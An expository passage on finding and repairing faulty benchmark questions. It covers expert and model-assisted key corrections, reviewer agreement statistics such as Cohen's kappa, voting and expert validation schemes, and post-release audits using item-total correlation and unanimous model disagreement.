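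Zhai and colleagues report that correcting the errors raised scores by an average of 7 to 10 points on the full set and 30 to 40 points on items with a faulty question or answer. Their detailed results show gains of 7.8 to 11.5 points on the full set for seven models. The ranking changed only in that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had tied at 30.0%, moved to 38.8% and 38.2%.

After the repairs, every model scored higher on the changed questions than on the full set. Grok 4.1, for example, got 43% of the changed questions right and 29% of the full set. HLE's model-failure filter may explain this, because it kept mainly hard questions but could also keep easy ones with wrong answer keys. Models can get those easy questions right once someone corrects the key.

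Scores would also rise if an expert wrongly accepted an answer that many models give. This could happen because models proposed some of the repairs and the experts could see the suggestions. Higher scores are therefore not enough to show that the repairs are right. Specialists who had seen neither the old key nor the models' answers could test the repairs by solving a random sample of the repaired questions.

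Running the model-failure filter again to make the repaired set as hard as before would remove questions that had become easy, but it would also favour questions whose repair introduced a wrong answer key.

### Repairs that add errors

Experts can introduce mistakes while correcting other people's. Vendrow and colleagues compared their work with MMLU-Redux, for which 14 experts had rechecked part of the MMLU benchmark. The two projects agreed on 99 of the 100 high-school mathematics questions they had in common. In the remaining question, an MMLU-Redux expert had accidentally changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

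One case in 100 is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even a 1% rate matters when most keys are already right. Suppose reviewers fix 80% of the wrong keys and spoil 1% of the correct ones. In a set of 1,000 questions with 100 wrong keys, they would leave 20 and add 9, for a total of 29. In a set with only 10 wrong keys, they would leave 2 and add about 10, for a total of about 12, which is slightly worse than before the review. A second person should therefore confirm every change to a key, especially in a benchmark that already has few errors.

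Models that rewrite questions introduce faults much more often. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions to rewrite from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and a list of each question's writing faults. The share of questions with two or more faults fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had a new fault. These percentages are rough because models counted the faults and agreed only moderately with human annotators. Some of the faults are also minor, such as options that aren't in numerical order.

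Adding wrong options to a question can accidentally give it a second correct answer. Models wrote extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, and the answer key gives "zero". A model added the option "does not change", which means the same thing. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. Scores fell, as intended, but part of the drop came from models choosing a correct option that was marked wrong.

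For this reason, *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) recommends counting the faults that an automated revision adds as well as those it removes.

*RealCompanion* measured the effect of each kind of repair. A late rewrite of the conversations had changed some facts, so questions written earlier no longer matched. For example, a question might ask about a Tuesday when the conversation now had a Wednesday. A model that had not helped to build the benchmark found content faults in 51.3% of the questions. Correcting the wording reduced this to 39.2%, and replacing the questions that were still faulty reduced it to 28.8%.

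At the end, 10.2% of the replacement questions were faulty, compared with 30.3% of the reworded ones. This suggests that replacement worked better, although the builders did not choose at random which questions to reword and which to replace. Of the unchanged questions, 31.7% were faulty, and these accounted for most of the remaining faults. A team that edits its source material should recheck every question based on the edited parts, including those reviewers have already approved.

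A repaired question should go through the same five steps as a new one, with a reviewer who did not write the repair. The team should keep the old wording and key next to the new ones, with the reason and evidence for the change, so that someone can reverse a bad repair. Even a careful revision will miss some faults. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), an expert found 16 invalid questions that the platinum revision had missed. The search also covered grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00", which reviewers can overlook if they read only the question and the key.

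## Who decides, and how their decisions are checked

Two people can follow the same checklist and still disagree about a question, so who makes the final decision affects which questions are kept. Benchmark teams have made that decision themselves or left it to a panel of voters, subject experts or a language model.

| Who decides | Cost | Useful knowledge | Conflict of interest | Typical errors |
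|---|---|---|---|---|
| The research team | Staff time, which few papers report | What the benchmark is for | Wants a large, difficult set that it can publish | Shared blind spots that nobody measures |
| Voters from the culture | Several paid judgements per question | Everyday customs | Earn more per hour by working fast | Reject customs that vary; accept common misconceptions |
| Subject experts | High pay and a lot of time per question | Specialist facts and methods | Small, unless they also write questions | Miss faults outside their own speciality |
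| A model judge | Very low | Broad, but weak on facts that few people write about | May favour facts that similar models know | Rejects true facts it can't confirm; repeats one mistake across the whole set |

### The research team

Members of the CUS-QA team made all the filtering decisions themselves. They had written the guidelines, so they knew what the benchmark was for and didn't have to train anyone. At one minute per question, checking all 4,999 would have taken about 83 hours.

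A team that judges alone usually leaves no evidence of how consistent its judgements were. The main text of Libovický and colleagues' paper, for example, reports no agreement figure for the decisions to reject questions. They do report agreement for a different task, in which two annotators independently rated each answer a language model gave to the finished questions. On whether the answer was correct, the annotators' Cohen's kappa (explained below) averaged 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement.

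The missing figure matters because the rejection rates differ. The team discarded 13% of the Czech text questions but 46% of the Ukrainian questions about pictures. The Ukrainian annotators may have written worse picture questions, or whoever checked them may have been stricter. If two members had judged the same 200 questions separately, readers would have some idea which explanation was right. At a minute per question, the second set of judgments would have taken less than four hours.

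Researchers also have an interest in the result. A team that has paid for 5,000 questions may be reluctant to discard half of them, and a team that wants a difficult benchmark may be too lenient with questions that models fail. These pressures work in opposite directions, so their overall effect is hard to guess from a rejection rate.

### A vote

In *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) left most of the decision to people from each culture. Their benchmark has 1,696 questions about everyday life in 45 countries and regions, such as what Singaporeans use to reserve a seat (a packet of tissues).

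The researchers collected more than 3,600 questions and removed those that weren't relevant to any region, which left more than 3,000. For each region, they then recruited five annotators who held its nationality and had mainly lived there before age 18. The annotators could select more than one of the four options, say that none was correct, or say that they didn't know. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five annotators selected the same option, which became the answer key. This requirement removed more than 40% of the questions.

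Five opinions per question come to more than 15,000 judgements, but each is quick because the annotators answer from their own experience. That experience is better evidence than an encyclopedia for a question about how people greet their grandparents.

The four-of-five rule is strict. If a share p of the population would select an option, the chance that at least four of five randomly chosen people select it is 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

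| Share of people who would select the option | Chance that it gets at least four votes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 19% |
| 60% | 34% |
| 70% | 53% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 92% |
| 95% | 98% |

An answer of "don't know" counts against a question just as choosing another option does. The vote therefore also removes obscure facts, and it sets a much higher standard than CUS-QA's threshold of 10,000 people. A fact that half the country knows has about a one-in-five chance of passing, unless people who don't know it guess correctly.

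Chiu and colleagues noticed that questions about Welsh customs could fail because the British annotators lived in England and said they didn't know. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they gave questions that had failed mainly for this reason to narrower groups, such as people living in Wales. They couldn't do the same elsewhere, because the recruitment website didn't allow such narrow selection for most countries. A custom limited to one region of Peru therefore probably had less chance of getting into the benchmark than a Welsh one.

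A vote can also remove questions on which a culture is divided. Czech families traditionally eat carp on Christmas Eve, but many have schnitzel instead. Suppose 60% have carp and 40% have schnitzel, and each of five annotators selects only what their own family eats. Carp gets four or more votes 34% of the time and schnitzel 9% of the time, so the vote usually removes the question. When the question survives, the answer key lists only schnitzel, the minority custom, about one time in five.

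Letting annotators select several options helps, because an annotator who knows both customs can select both. Of the final questions, 142 have more than one correct option. But multiple selection relies on annotators thinking about families other than their own. A team that wants to test whether models know about such differences could keep the divided questions in a separate group and publish each option's share of the votes, preferably with more than five people voting.

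Voting works better for questions about customs than for questions about facts. If four of five Czech annotators wrongly think the Battle of White Mountain took place in 1618, then 1618 becomes the answer in the key. One person with a reference book is more reliable for dates than five people answering from memory.

The voters may also be unrepresentative. Over 98% of CulturalBench's annotators for North Africa were under 40, and 67% were men. They may agree about a wedding custom that older women would describe differently. The researchers had little choice in some places. For example, the recruitment website had fewer than 30 active annotators from Bangladesh.

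The vote also affects the human score. Chiu and colleagues report that people answer 92.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 61.5% for the best model tested on the harder version. If the human figure comes from the same five annotators, it could hardly have been below 80%, because the researchers kept only questions on which at least four agreed. A new group of annotators from each country would give a fairer comparison.

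### Subject experts

Voting is of little use for checking graduate-level chemistry questions, because most people don't know the answers. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou et al., 2023) used experts to validate its multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and this procedure influenced many later benchmarks.

An expert wrote each question, and a second expert in the same field answered it and suggested improvements. The writer could then revise the question before a third expert answered it. Three skilled people from other fields also tried to answer it with full access to the web, to show that the answer was hard to find by searching. They each spent more than half an hour per question on average, so their attempts at the 546 questions in the largest version would have taken more than 800 hours in total.

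The experts matched the answer key 65% of the time, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. The people from other fields got 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Rein and colleagues used these results to make smaller, stricter sets, including a main set of 448 questions and a Diamond set of 198. In the Diamond set, both validating experts' answers matched the key, and most of the people from other fields got each question wrong. Requiring both experts to match the key makes a large difference when they are unsure. If two people guess among four options, there is a 44% chance that at least one matches the key, but only a 6% chance that both do.

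Discussing mistakes afterwards is a way to adjudicate disagreements between the expert and the question writer. It can keep a good question from failing because an expert made a slip in the algebra. But it favors the writer, since the expert reads the writer's explanation and may find a wrong argument convincing. GPQA also gave writers a reason to want agreement by paying them bonuses when experts matched the answer key and non-experts didn't. An adjudicator with no stake in the question is safer, such as the project experts who chose between rival repairs for HLE-Verified.

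Time is the main constraint on expert review. The reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) had relevant degrees, but they often could not work out the answer in the few minutes they had for each question. A physicist who reads a solution without checking it may add little more than a careful non-physicist would. A team's report that experts reviewed its questions is easier to judge if it also states whether those experts answered the questions and how long they had.

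### Checking that reviewers follow the guidelines

Whoever decides, a team needs to know whether different reviewers apply the annotation guidelines in the same way. The usual check has five parts:

1. In a pilot round, all the reviewers judge the same questions separately.
2. They discuss the disagreements and turn the settled cases into shared examples, each with a reason.
3. During the main review, a second person judges a random sample of the questions without seeing the first decision.
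4. The team calculates an agreement statistic from the decisions people made before any discussion.
5. If agreement is poor, the team revises the instructions and rechecks earlier decisions that the new wording affects.

The shared examples are most useful when they are close to the limit, like the question about the current mayor of Kopřivnice.

About 50 questions can be enough to expose an unclear rule, but they are too few to measure agreement, because reviewers who reject about 10% of questions will reject only around five. The team can use 200 questions or add some with known faults. The added questions also test whether reviewers notice faults, which agreement alone can't show because two careless reviewers who approve everything agree perfectly.

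Step 4 specifies decisions made before discussion because reviewers who talk until they agree will always end with 100% agreement. The double review is also worth repeating later in the project, since people often become stricter or more lenient after several hundred questions.

Written instructions should match the verdicts reviewers can record. In CARTE, the instructions told volunteers to choose "Validate" or "Reject", but the published results have three verdicts: correct, incorrect and uncertain. Someone repeating the procedure from the instructions would have no way to record a question as uncertain.

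### Cohen's kappa

The simplest agreement statistic is the share of questions on which two reviewers make the same decision. It can be misleading when rejections are rare. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 questions:

| | B rejects | B keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A rejects** | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| **A keeps** | 5 | 89 | 94 |
| **Total** | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 questions, but nearly all of that agreement comes from keeping questions that hardly anyone would reject. They agreed on only one of the 11 questions that at least one of them rejected.

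Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each kept their own rejection rate but chose the questions at random. It is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Here p_o is 0.90. Both reviewers would reject the same question by chance 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 of the time, and both would keep it 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 of the time. So p_e is 0.8872, and

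κ = (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) ≈ 0.11.

This agreement is barely better than chance. If the reviewers had each rejected half the questions and still agreed on 90, p_e would have been 0.5 and kappa would have been 0.8.

The ratings of model answers in CUS-QA show the same effect in real data. For Czech answers, kappa for correctness was 0.91 on the text questions and 0.65 on the picture questions, but the raters may have agreed almost equally often on both. On average, the models got about 37% of the text questions and about 8% of the picture questions right. If each rater accepted answers at those rates, the kappas correspond to raw agreement of about 96% and 95%. Correct answers to the picture questions were so rare that a few disagreements reduced kappa sharply.

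Kappa is also unstable when rejections are rare. If reviewers A and B had agreed on two rejections instead of one, with the same totals, kappa would have risen from 0.11 to 0.29. A team should therefore publish the whole two-by-two table along with kappa, so that readers can see how many rejections it depends on.

A high kappa shows that reviewers are consistent, not that they are right.

### A reported case: AISE-Bench

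*AISE-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an agreement figure that is difficult to interpret. The benchmark tests whether models can answer questions by searching databases of academic papers, authors, journals and institutions. Each item includes the answer, its references and the sequence of searches that leads to the answer, so a reviewer has a lot to check.

The annotators worked on more than 6,000 candidates, and reviewers completed more than 4,000 reviews. In the end, 1,133 items passed. Each item had at least one expert check, and 250 had two. Reviewers had to explain any mistake they found so that someone could correct the item. The 150 questions in the main test all came from the 250 items checked twice, which is a sensible use of a limited number of second reviews.

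The reviewers reached an agreement of 0.6608 on 356 samples with complex answers and reasoning. Zhang and colleagues call this reliable but don't name the statistic, and the number's meaning depends heavily on which one they used. If it is the raw share of samples on which reviewers agreed, it may not be far above chance, since reviewers who each passed a random 30% of the samples would agree 58% of the time.

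| If 0.66 is | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 66% | 0.19 |
| Cohen's kappa | 86% | 0.66 |

A kappa of 0.66 would be respectable for such complicated items. Raw agreement of 66% would mean that the reviewers disagreed on about a third of the samples, and that many of the 883 items checked only once might have had a different result with another reviewer. Naming the statistic and reporting the share of samples that each reviewer passed would have resolved the ambiguity.

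### A model judge after two volunteers: CARTE

CARTE's builders first read the French source documents themselves to check their language, accuracy and regional relevance. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote most of the 4,354 candidate questions from these documents. The candidates included 233 questions about regional varieties of French, which Gemini and ChatGPT had already screened for grammar, naturalness, suitability for the region and clues that gave away the answer.

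Two unpaid volunteers reviewed 1,092 of the candidates, taken from every topic and region. They saw each question with its answer key and an explanation, and they could search the internet if they weren't sure. They judged 970 correct (88.8%), 79 incorrect (7.2%) and 43 uncertain (3.9%). The counts add up to one verdict per question, so they don't show how often the two volunteers would have agreed. The volunteers often flagged national questions labelled as regional, questions about other countries, and correct but unnaturally worded questions.

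Claude Opus 5 screened the other 3,262 questions. It received the volunteers' verdicts and comments as a guide, and gave each question a verdict and a score for regional specificity based partly on the substitution test. It could also change the wording, options or answer. After this stage, 3,173 questions remained.

| Stage | Questions examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 1,092 | 970 correct, 79 incorrect, 43 uncertain |
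| Model judge | 3,262 | 3,173 left, including those from the volunteers |
| Test on 32 models | 3,173 | 190 that fewer than 10% of the models answered correctly |
| Second review by volunteers | 190 | 41 removed and 149 confirmed |
| Finished benchmark | | 3,132 |

On each of the 190 questions sent back to the volunteers, at most three of the 32 models were right. Random guessing among the four real options (the fifth was "I don't know") would have made about eight right. On most of these questions, then, many models must have chosen the same wrong option, which made the questions worth rechecking.

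The reviewers rejected 41 of the 190 questions, or 22%, usually because statistical sources conflicted or more than one answer was defensible. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues take the 149 confirmed questions as evidence that the hard part of the benchmark is valid. This is reasonable, since the reviewers researched the answers this time. But if they could again see the answer key while doing so, they may still have confirmed some wrong answers.

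Gemini 3.8 Flash, a stronger model that wasn't among the 32, matched the key on 88.8% of the hard questions, so most of those keys are probably right. But an earlier Gemini model wrote the questions, and the two may share some mistakes, which weakens this evidence. GLM-5.3, from another company, matched the key on 68.5%.

### Why the judge rejected more than the volunteers

The volunteers did not approve 122 of their 1,092 questions (11%). If the 3,173 remaining questions include all 970 that the volunteers approved and none that they didn't, the judge kept 2,203 of its 3,262 questions and rejected 1,059 (32%), nearly three times the volunteers' rate.

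The judge's exact rejection rate depends on what happened to the volunteers' questions. If the judge repaired and kept all 43 uncertain ones, it rejected 34% of its own. If it also removed some approved questions because they weren't regional enough, it rejected less than 32%. The two stages together removed 27% of all candidates, so the judge must have been much stricter than the volunteers unless it overruled a very large number of their verdicts. The builders say human verdicts took precedence.

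Chance can't explain the gap either. If the volunteers' questions were a random sample, the margin of error on their 11% would be about two percentage points. But the sample may not have been random, because although the builders drew it from every topic and region, the volunteers could still have received more of the better questions.

The instructions probably explain much of the difference between the volunteers' decisions and the judge's. Volunteers were told to approve a question if it was clear enough, relevant and had a defensible answer, and to reject it only for significant problems. They were also told not to reject a fact just because it was unfamiliar. The judge had to mark a question incorrect unless it had explicitly determined that the question was correct. Volunteers would therefore tend to approve doubtful questions that the judge would mark incorrect.

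The judge may also have rejected questions for faults that volunteers had only mentioned. A volunteer could mark a question correct but comment that it was about the whole of France or sounded unnatural, and the builders gave the judge these comments as examples of the standard they wanted.

Differences in evidence may also have mattered. The volunteers could look up a local statistic from 2011. The judge received a file with the question, options, key and explanation, but the builders don't list source documents or web searches among its materials. If it worked from that file alone, it would have had trouble confirming the little-known local facts that CARTE is meant to test. Rejecting questions about those facts would make the benchmark easier for models like the judge.

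On the other hand, the volunteers may have been too lenient. They saw the answer key before deciding, they were unpaid, and two people can't know 13 regions well.

If the volunteers' standard was right and the two groups of questions were equally good, the judge discarded nearly 700 questions that should have stayed. If the judge's standard was right, the volunteers should have rejected about 230 of the 970 questions they approved. The gap is more surprising because the judge could have saved some faulty questions by rewriting them, while the volunteers could only reject them.

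Only 13 of the 233 questions about regional varieties of French (6%) dropped out during the whole process, compared with 29% of the other candidates. Two models had screened these regional questions earlier and had probably removed many of the weaker ones. A judge's rejection rate therefore depends heavily on any earlier screening.

The builders could check from their records how many of the 41 questions removed in the second review had been approved by the volunteers. The volunteers had approved about 31% of the 3,173 surviving questions, so if both routes let through faulty questions equally often, about 13 of the 41 should have come from them. A much higher number would suggest that the volunteers had been too lenient.

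A direct test would be to run the judge on the 1,092 reviewed questions without showing it the volunteers' verdicts. The builders could then compare the two sets of decisions in a two-by-two table, calculate kappa and read the questions on which the judge and the volunteers disagreed. Someone who didn't know either verdict could research 100 of the questions that only the judge had rejected. If most of them were sound, the builders would have good reason to restore some of the questions the judge had discarded.

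## Using models and statistics to find faulty items after release

A published benchmark usually has too many questions for experts to recheck them all. MMLU, for example, has about 14,000 in 57 subjects. Auditors therefore use models' answers to flag suspicious questions and ask experts to re-examine only those. Corrections can change a ranking a great deal. According to *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before Vendrow and colleagues revised the benchmark and the second-highest afterwards.

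Precision and recall measure how well a flagging method works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty items that the method flags. If a benchmark of 1,000 items has 50 faulty ones, and an auditor flags 40 items, of which 30 are faulty, precision is 30/40, or 75%, and recall is 30/50, or 60%. Experts can measure precision by checking the flagged items, but recall also depends on how many unflagged items are faulty.

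### Questions that better models get wrong

Models with high overall scores should do better on a sound question than models with low overall scores. If they do worse, the question, answer key or grading may be faulty.

In the cookie problem, for example, the key is 2, but the correct answer to the question as written is 14. In the invented results below, some of the weaker models divide 28 by 14 and match the key, while the two strongest answer 14 and are marked wrong.

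| Model | Score on the whole benchmark | A sound question | The cookie problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| D | 70% | 0 | 1 |
| E | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| F | 90% | 1 | 0 |

The item-total correlation measures how closely the marks on one question follow the overall scores, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 0.68 for the sound question and −0.49 for the cookie problem. The models that got the point for the cookie problem average 57% on the whole benchmark, compared with 73% for the others. With only six models, a negative figure could easily be due to chance, so a real audit needs many more models.

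*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* derives the expected range from an assumption behind most leaderboards, which is that a model's total score contains everything the results can reveal about its ability. This assumption leads to the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. If a language model has ability θ and a question has difficulty z, the chance of a correct answer is

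1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z)).

If a model's chance of answering correctly rises with its ability on every question, however hard, then models that get one question right should tend to get the others right too. Every question should therefore correlate positively with the total score. A negative correlation means that the question doesn't fit the assumption.

A sound question can fail to fit if the benchmark tests several skills and the question depends on one that otherwise weak models happen to have. A question about Thai grammar, for example, could favour small models trained mainly on Thai. An expert therefore still has to read the question to judge whether it is faulty.

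The Stanford researchers who developed the method tried it on nine benchmarks, using the results of 40 to 91 models on each. They ranked the questions by each one's average tetrachoric correlation with all the others. This related statistic estimates how strongly success on one question goes with success on another. Experts then examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, they confirmed faults in 42 of the 50, a precision of 84%. Precision was lower on the other benchmarks, so an auditor should not expect 84% on a new one.

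A faulty prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, was meant to test whether models would write a negative stereotype. It asked for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" is British slang for a woman. Models that didn't know the slang wrote harmless stories about birds and scored higher. The Stanford AI Lab describes a Thai exam question that asked how many nouns a passage contained. Scanning software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as three in the correct option.

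The count of faults includes errors by the program that grades the answers, so the 84% probably overstates the share of flagged questions with wrong keys. When people checked the first 100 questions of GSM8K, they found about 30 faulty, of which roughly 28 were grading faults, about one had a wrong key and one was ambiguous. Grading faults make scores wrong, but a team can fix them by changing the program and leaving the questions as they are.

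The researchers tested their statistics' recall on 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which Vendrow and colleagues had marked as faulty. The statistics found more of the 88 than did simpler signals such as the variation in the models' answers. But the rate of discovery fell quickly after the first flags, and none of the statistics found every fault. Even fifty correct flags would cover only 57% of the 88.

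The researchers recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because precision rose with the number and variety of models. Few teams could afford to run that many themselves, but public leaderboards already have the results. The calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 questions.

The method can't flag a question on which every model got the same mark, because there is no correlation to calculate without variation, so auditors need another signal for these questions. If all six models had answered 14 to the cookie problem, they would all have been wrong by the key and the statistic would have been undefined.

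### Unanimous disagreement with the key

The simplest sign of a faulty question is that all the models choose the same answer and it isn't the one in the key. Testing this sign requires a list of known errors, such as the expert corrections in MMLU-Redux. Gema, Leang and colleagues introduced these corrections in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed, and estimated that about 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain an error. Some of the errors were copying mistakes, in which the original source gave B as the answer and MMLU recorded C.

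Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used these corrections in a December 2026 study, reported by EconoTimes. They ran twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 of these, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it differed from the one in the answer key.

One question asked how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system would affect US net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both would fall, but all twelve models answered that net exports would fall and GDP would stay the same. The models were right, because the purchase adds as much to consumer spending as it subtracts from net exports.

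MMLU-Redux had already found the key wrong in 34 of the 69 disputes. Yue and Vance found it wrong in another 29 and left six unresolved. The key was therefore wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and precision is between 91% and 100%, depending on how many of the six unresolved keys are wrong.

The models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the 63 cases. In one of the other two, no option was fully correct, and in the other, the experts chose an option that differed from both the key and the models' answer. Automatically replacing each disputed key with the models' answer would have replaced one error with another in those two cases.

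Recall was much lower. The 5,406 questions included 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had corrected, and the twelve models unanimously opposed only 34 of those keys, or 40%. An auditor who relied on unanimity would have missed the other 51. The 29 newly found errors show that the expert recheck had also missed some. They can't be added to the recall calculation because Yue and Vance found them by looking for unanimity, and nobody knows how many errors both searches missed.

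Requiring twelve models to agree naturally leads to low recall. If each model has an independent 90% chance of correctly answering a question whose answer key is wrong, all twelve will do so only 28% of the time. The table shows how the chance of flagging such a question would change with the rule.

| Rule for flagging a question | Chance of flagging a wrong key |
|---|---|
| All 3 of 3 models give the right answer | 73% |
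| All 6 of 6 | 53% |
| All 12 of 12 | 28% |
| At least 10 of 12 | 89% |

A weak model is especially harmful when models must be unanimous to flag a question. If it guesses among four options, it will match a wrong key a quarter of the time and prevent the flag. Allowing one or two dissenters avoids this but gives experts more sound questions to read.

The unanimous rule flags many more questions when the panel of models is small. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used only three models to apply the rule to MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. It flagged 134 questions, or 8.9%, compared with 1.3% in Yue and Vance's study. For 17 of the 134, only two models had given a readable answer. The researchers call the flagged questions "candidates" and collected no new human answers to measure precision.

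Auditors can also use a model's confidence to rank questions, so that experts check the most suspicious ones first. A yes-or-no flag doesn't provide this order. Some models report a probability for each option, and a question is suspicious if a model gives 99% to an option other than the key. The ranking helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, which isn't always true.

### Asking a model to check the key

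The methods described so far use only the models' answers. An auditor can also give a model the question and its answer key and ask whether the key is right. This takes longer per question, so it makes sense to start with the questions most likely to be faulty.

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then audited the answer keys of three groups of questions and could label a key wrong, outdated or ambiguous.

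| Group of questions | Audited | Flags upheld | Share | Questions audited per upheld flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed the question | 107 | 65 | 61% | 1.6 |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 13% | 7.4 |
| All twelve models matched the key | 60 | 0 | 0% | None found |

One question that all twelve models missed is about a study of stroke patients. It asks whether the Barthel index, a measure of how well someone manages everyday activities, is adequate "alone" for judging recovery. The keyed answer is "yes", but every model answered "no". Other questions in this group had garbled options, or depended on whether a cautious research finding should count as "yes" or "maybe". On 94 of the 107 questions, at least eight models chose the same answer.

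The first group is the best place to start, but an auditor who checked only that group would have missed 60 of the 125 upheld flags. The audit didn't cover the more than 1,000 questions outside all three groups, including those that the leading models answered correctly and some weaker models missed.

No clinician confirmed the flags, so these percentages are not strictly precision. If Claude makes the same mistake as the twelve models, it will reject a correct key. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe the pattern of shared answers as a reason for review, not as proof of errors. They also found that removing all 125 questions did not change the ranking of the twelve models.

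The absence of flags in the third group, the 1,448 questions on which all twelve models matched the key, is only limited evidence that those questions are sound. If 5% of them (about 72) were faulty, a random sample of 60 would still contain no faulty questions about one time in 20. Treating the absence of flags as an absence of faults also assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. If a key repeats an error common in medical textbooks, the twelve models and Claude may all have learned it.

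A team can test its auditor by changing some correct answer keys to randomly chosen wrong options, mixing those questions with unchanged ones and counting how many of the changes the auditor reports. This test will probably overstate how well the auditor finds real errors, because a random wrong option is easier to reject than one an expert believed was correct.

An auditor's precision also depends on the kind of fault. The Stanford researchers gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 questions of GSM8K, each with its answer key and several models' responses, and 98% of its flags were right. Most of those faults were in the grading, and o1 could detect them by matching equivalent answers such as "$7.00" and "7". Deciding whether a medical answer key is out of date, by contrast, requires knowledge of current practice.

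### The FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. Only twelve are public, so outsiders can't check the rest.

Before the audit, people found faults one or two at a time. In a LessWrong post, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a reader called the first public sample problem nonsense as stated. The problem's author confirmed that it contained a meaningless formula, which Epoch AI then fixed. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch AI found two more faulty problems while testing GPT-5.2 and gave several models credit for answers it had marked wrong.

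In May 2026 Epoch AI announced an AI-assisted systematic review. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of these flags were valid, but planned a thorough human review before releasing new scores.

The corrected version came out on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the changes affected 42% of the problems.

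| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (research level) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The share of faulty problems was similar, at 43% in Tiers 1–3 and 38% in Tier 4. But Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and only 5 of the 128 in Tiers 1–3, possibly because harder problems are more difficult to repair.

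Epoch AI's notices don't give the number of flags that human reviewers rejected, so precision can't be calculated, but the dates allow a rough estimate of recall. The May flags covered a third of the 350 problems, or about 117, and the final count of faulty problems was 147. Even if every May flag was right, at least 30 faulty problems had not yet been flagged, so the May flags covered at most about 80% of the errors that Epoch AI eventually addressed. The review was still under way in May, so either people or later AI checks could have found the others.

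Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all the scores rose while the ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. That leaves fewer than 40 apparent mistakes in Tiers 1–3, few enough for mathematicians to recheck them all.

The audit is evidence against relying on expert vetting alone. It is weaker evidence of how well AI can audit, because Epoch AI combined AI flags with human review and did not report how each performed.

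### Why models agree on wrong answers

Language models' mistakes are related, so a dozen models may choose the same wrong option, which would almost never happen if they made mistakes independently. *Shared Imagination* points out that most language models have similar designs, learn from similar collections of books, websites and code, and go through similar training afterwards. It found that models agree surprisingly often even about invented content, where there is no fact to learn.

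The MMStar audit measured how often this happens with real questions. When two of its three models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with the 26% or 27% expected by chance. That gap is too large to ignore, although some of these shared "mistakes" are probably correct answers to questions with wrong keys.

Precision can fall sharply. Suppose a four-option benchmark has 10,000 questions, 200 of them with wrong keys, and two models each answer 90% of the questions correctly. The auditor flags a question when both models choose the same option and the key lists a different one.

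| | Independent mistakes | Related mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that both models get wrong | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that they choose the same wrong option | 33% | 70% |
| Sound questions flagged | 33 | 343 |
| Questions with wrong keys flagged | 162 | 170 |
| Precision | 83% | 33% |

The figures in the second column are assumptions, except the 70%, which is close to the MMStar result. When mistakes are related, the auditor catches slightly more wrong keys, but experts have to read ten times as many sound questions.

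Unanimous models are wrong more often on subjects that are harder for them. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers to each of many medical questions. On three benchmarks, all eight agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions, and the shared answer was wrong in 13% to 22% of these cases. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, all eight agreed on 29% of the questions, and the shared answer was wrong 79% of the time. Flagging every question there whose unanimous answer differs from the answer key would mean asking experts to recheck about 23% of the benchmark.

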